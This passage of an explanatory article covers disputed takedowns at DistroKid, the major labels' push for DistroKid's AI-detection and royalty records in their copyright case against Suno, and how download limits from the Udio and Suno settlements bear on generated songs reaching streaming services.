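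As 中央社 pointed out, there is no evidence that an AI detector caused these removals. The details fit a disputed copyright match better. One of McGwire's songs used a backing track he had bought, so fingerprinting could have matched it to a song by someone else who had bought the same track. That is a guess, and some of the musicians' claims to the music are also unproven.

The safe-harbour law includes an appeal. A valid notice has to identify the work that was copied. The uploader can then send a counter-notice swearing that the removal was a mistake, and the host restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. Hosts can choose whether to follow this procedure. Following it protects them from being sued by their customer, but a distributor's contract may already let it remove music whenever it likes. Sahunta wasn't told which work had allegedly been copied, which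 a valid notice would have had to identify.

This gives a distributor more reason to remove music than to leave it up. Leaving up one of Universal's recordings could cost DistroKid up to $150,000, while removing a musician's own album by mistake might cost it a $24.99 subscription. Requiring DistroKid to name the claimant and the allegedly copied recording would be an easy improvement, since it must have had some reason for each removal.

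### The labels' request for DistroKid's AI records

Universal and Sony are also seeking information from DistroKid for a separate case against Suno. The major labels sued Suno in Massachusetts in June 2024, alleging that it had trained its models on their recordings without permission. *Apple fights Suno deposition demand ahead of December 1 hearing* (Boles, 2026) reports that the case covers 560 recordings, worth up to $84 million in statutory damages. Warner settled in November 2025. In September 2026, Universal and Sony filed a second suit over another 60,202 recordings, raising the theoretical maximum damages by about $9 billion.

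Suno's main defence is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other things, whether the copying harms the market for the original. Universal and Sony therefore want to show that songs made with Suno compete with theirs, but Suno doesn't track a song after a user exports it. DistroKid may have better records because it runs AI-detection software and handles the royalties.

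Houghton reports that in October 2026 the two companies asked a federal court in Manhattan to make DistroKid disclose how many tracks its software analyses each month, how many it flags as AI-generated and how much those tracks earn. The filing is a request for evidence, not another lawsuit against DistroKid, despite Houghton's headline. DistroKid replied that it was a third party and would continue to cooperate with the legal process. DistroKid had until 4 December to respond, and no ruling had been reported by then.

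The earnings would be the most useful of the three figures. A large number of flagged tracks is weak evidence of harm if hardly anyone plays them, and DistroKid's detector may also flag partly generated music or songs from other generators. Apple has already supplied a spreadsheet of tracks that it identified as made with Suno, with play counts, according to PayAuthors' *Apple asks a court to quash Suno's deposition subpoena* (2026). Matching that spreadsheet with DistroKid's records would show whether people play Suno songs and what their uploaders earn.

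Suno argues that such songs can't reduce the labels' income because the labels' contracts with streaming services guarantee them minimum payments and keep AI music out of the royalty pool. However, Apple has said that it does not currently exclude AI-generated content from its pool. Suno also wants Apple to testify about its licensing talks, which Apple is resisting.

Universal's own statements may not help its case. Michael Nash, a Universal executive, told investors in March that its agreements contained "anti-AI dilution provisions" and that the company saw no sign of a material revenue loss from AI dilution. Deezer's figures also imply small losses. The labels could still argue that the harm will grow, since a court can consider the potential market as well as present sales.

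Courts haven't settled whether this kind of competition weighs against fair use. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed in cases brought by book authors. Judge Chhabria wrote that flooding a market with generated works could defeat fair use, while Judge Alsup compared the complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write. DistroKid's records would matter much more under Chhabria's approach.

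### Limits on downloads from generators

Record companies can also try to stop generated songs before they reach a distributor. Universal did this when it settled its copyright case against Udio in October 2025. Udio switched off downloads at the same time, so that songs stay inside its app. The two companies planned a subscription service, trained on licensed music, where people could customise, stream and share songs (Bloomberg, *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio*, 2025). Warner settled with Udio the following month and agreed to launch a joint platform, according to Claims Journal (2025), while Sony was still suing Udio a year later.

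Warner accepted looser terms from Suno. When the companies announced their settlement in November 2025, they said free users would be able to play and share songs but not download them, while paying users would have a monthly download limit and could buy more. Suno Studio would keep unlimited downloads.

Udio's limit was still in place in November 2026. Suno's caps did not begin until ten months after the deal, and they are slightly more generous than the announcement suggested, because free users get a few downloads. Studio is still exempt.

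Even without that exemption, the caps would allow a very large number of songs. Suno had 2 million paying subscribers in February 2026. If each downloaded 20 songs a month, the total would be 40 million, about 15 times the number of generated tracks Deezer receives. The caps restrict a few heavy users but not the total. There is no sign yet that the caps have reduced uploads. On 6 November, two months after the caps began, generated tracks passed 60% of Tidal's deliveries.

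A closed app like Udio's would affect far more generated tracks if Suno adopted it, since 94% of those Tidal had tagged came from Suno. Universal and Sony could demand such terms in a settlement. Suno would have a strong reason to refuse, because people who pay to release their songs could move to another generator, including an open-source model that no record company can shut down.
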